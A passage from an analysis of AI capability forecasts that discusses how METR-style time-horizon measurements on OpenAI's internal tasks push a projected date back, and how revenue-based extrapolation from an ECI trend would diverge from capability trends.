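| OpenAI's own tasks, 80% | 16 min, October 2026 | 19 months | 2041 |

At 50% success, switching from the benchmark to OpenAI's own tasks delays the forecast date by about two years. The lower starting point accounts for 16 months and the slower growth for 9. If the starting point is low mainly because OpenAI's employees work faster than METR's baseliners, most of those 16 months come from timing the same work with faster people. The 2041 date deserves little weight because it comes from extrapolating a three-minute change in an estimated horizon across more than nine doublings.

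Revenue can move a forecast just as far. The ECI's trend reaches 200 in late 2028, 33 points above GPT-6 Astra's score. By the AI Futures Project's ratio, revenue should rise about 158-fold over those 33 points. If it only tripled each year, a forecaster who relied on revenue would predict that level of capability for the spring of 2031. But a 158-fold rise would take a hypothetical company from $50 billion a year to almost $8 trillion, about a quarter of US economic output. Revenue will probably fall behind the ratio well before it gets that high, even if the models keep improving at their present rate.
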